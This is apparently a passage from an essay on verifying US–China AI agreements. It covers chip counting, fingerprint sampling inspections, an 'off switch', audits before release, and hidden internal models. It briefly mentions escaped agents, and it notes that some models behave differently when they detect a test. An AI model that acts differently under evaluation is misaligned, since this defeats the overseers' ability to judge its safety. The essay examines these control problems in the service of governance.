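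Some promises require giving up more than others. Reporting an escaped agent would bring little more than embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some secrets. Testing a model before release demands more, but developers already do much of it. A company that holds back a leading model could lose billions, and its country could lose its lead, so this part of the testing norm is most like the commitments that failed.

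Routine contact is increasing but fragile. Evangelista points out that Pugwash was special because Soviet and American scientists had few other ways to meet. Chinese and American researchers have many more contacts, and he isn't sure that scientists have the same access to leaders in Beijing as they once had in Moscow. The US and China also have no AI equivalent of the permanent commission that the Soviet and American governments had for dealing with suspected breaches.

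Visible compliance is the condition that AI most lacks. It is also the one that engineers have the best chance of improving.

### Checking limits on training

Most proposals start with chips, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would occupy about 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That many chips would fit in an ordinary building. A run a hundred times larger would need about 320,000 chips over the same period and several hundred megawatts of power, as much as a city uses, and satellites can find a site of that size.

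Barnett and Scher want governments to use this visibility to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they choose. They admit it would be difficult to build. Their paper lists about 400 open research questions about AI governance, including which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt and how to check that nobody was using known chips to break it. They also warn that training might not always need many thousands of advanced chips.

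In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a company is doing inside a data centre:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained its models, and declares it to an inspector.
3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips and checks whether their fingerprints match the record, repeating parts of the training if necessary.
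4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret supply.

Sampling makes the inspector's job manageable. Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips to train a forbidden model. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. That holds whether the company owns 50,000 chips or a million. But sampling works only if the fingerprints are accurate and the inspector can reach every chip, and it misses chips that the company never declared. China already has a large stock of untracked chips, including smuggled ones.

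Each government would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking the location of exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors. Nvidia denied it. A monitoring device that Chinese and American engineers built together would be easier to accept, but it would take years to design and test. Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states use several independent methods at once, including features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

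Progress in AI weakens any fixed limit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, and would soon be monitoring universities and small companies as well as a few large ones. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had an easier task because the cost of radars and launchers did not fall that quickly.

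### Checking limits on release

Checking a promise to test models before release requires other kinds of evidence. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe an international body that could audit developers, evaluate models and issue certificates. They expect adequate monitoring to be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides, but think great powers might accept some monitoring because they share an interest in safe systems.

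An auditor could take a fingerprint of the model she tests and later check that the company is selling the same one. This would catch a company that swapped in an untested model, but not one that gave the tested model new tools, such as access to laboratory equipment, which can make a model more dangerous without changing its fingerprint. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good score may not mean the model is safe.

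The American worry about the biological weapons inspections applies here too, because an inspector who sees enough of a model to judge its dangers may learn how to copy it. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem by using instruments that give only a yes-or-no result and don't reveal a warhead's design. For AI, a sealed computer could run an agreed test and show only whether the model passed, provided both governments had checked the machine and the questions beforehand.

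Models that companies use only internally are the hardest to check. A government could keep such a model for its own hackers or researchers while honouring every promise about public release, much as the Soviet Union hid its weapons work behind a civilian organisation. Outsiders would probably learn of it only through an accident, a spy or a whistleblower, and whistleblowers would face far greater danger in China than in Europe.
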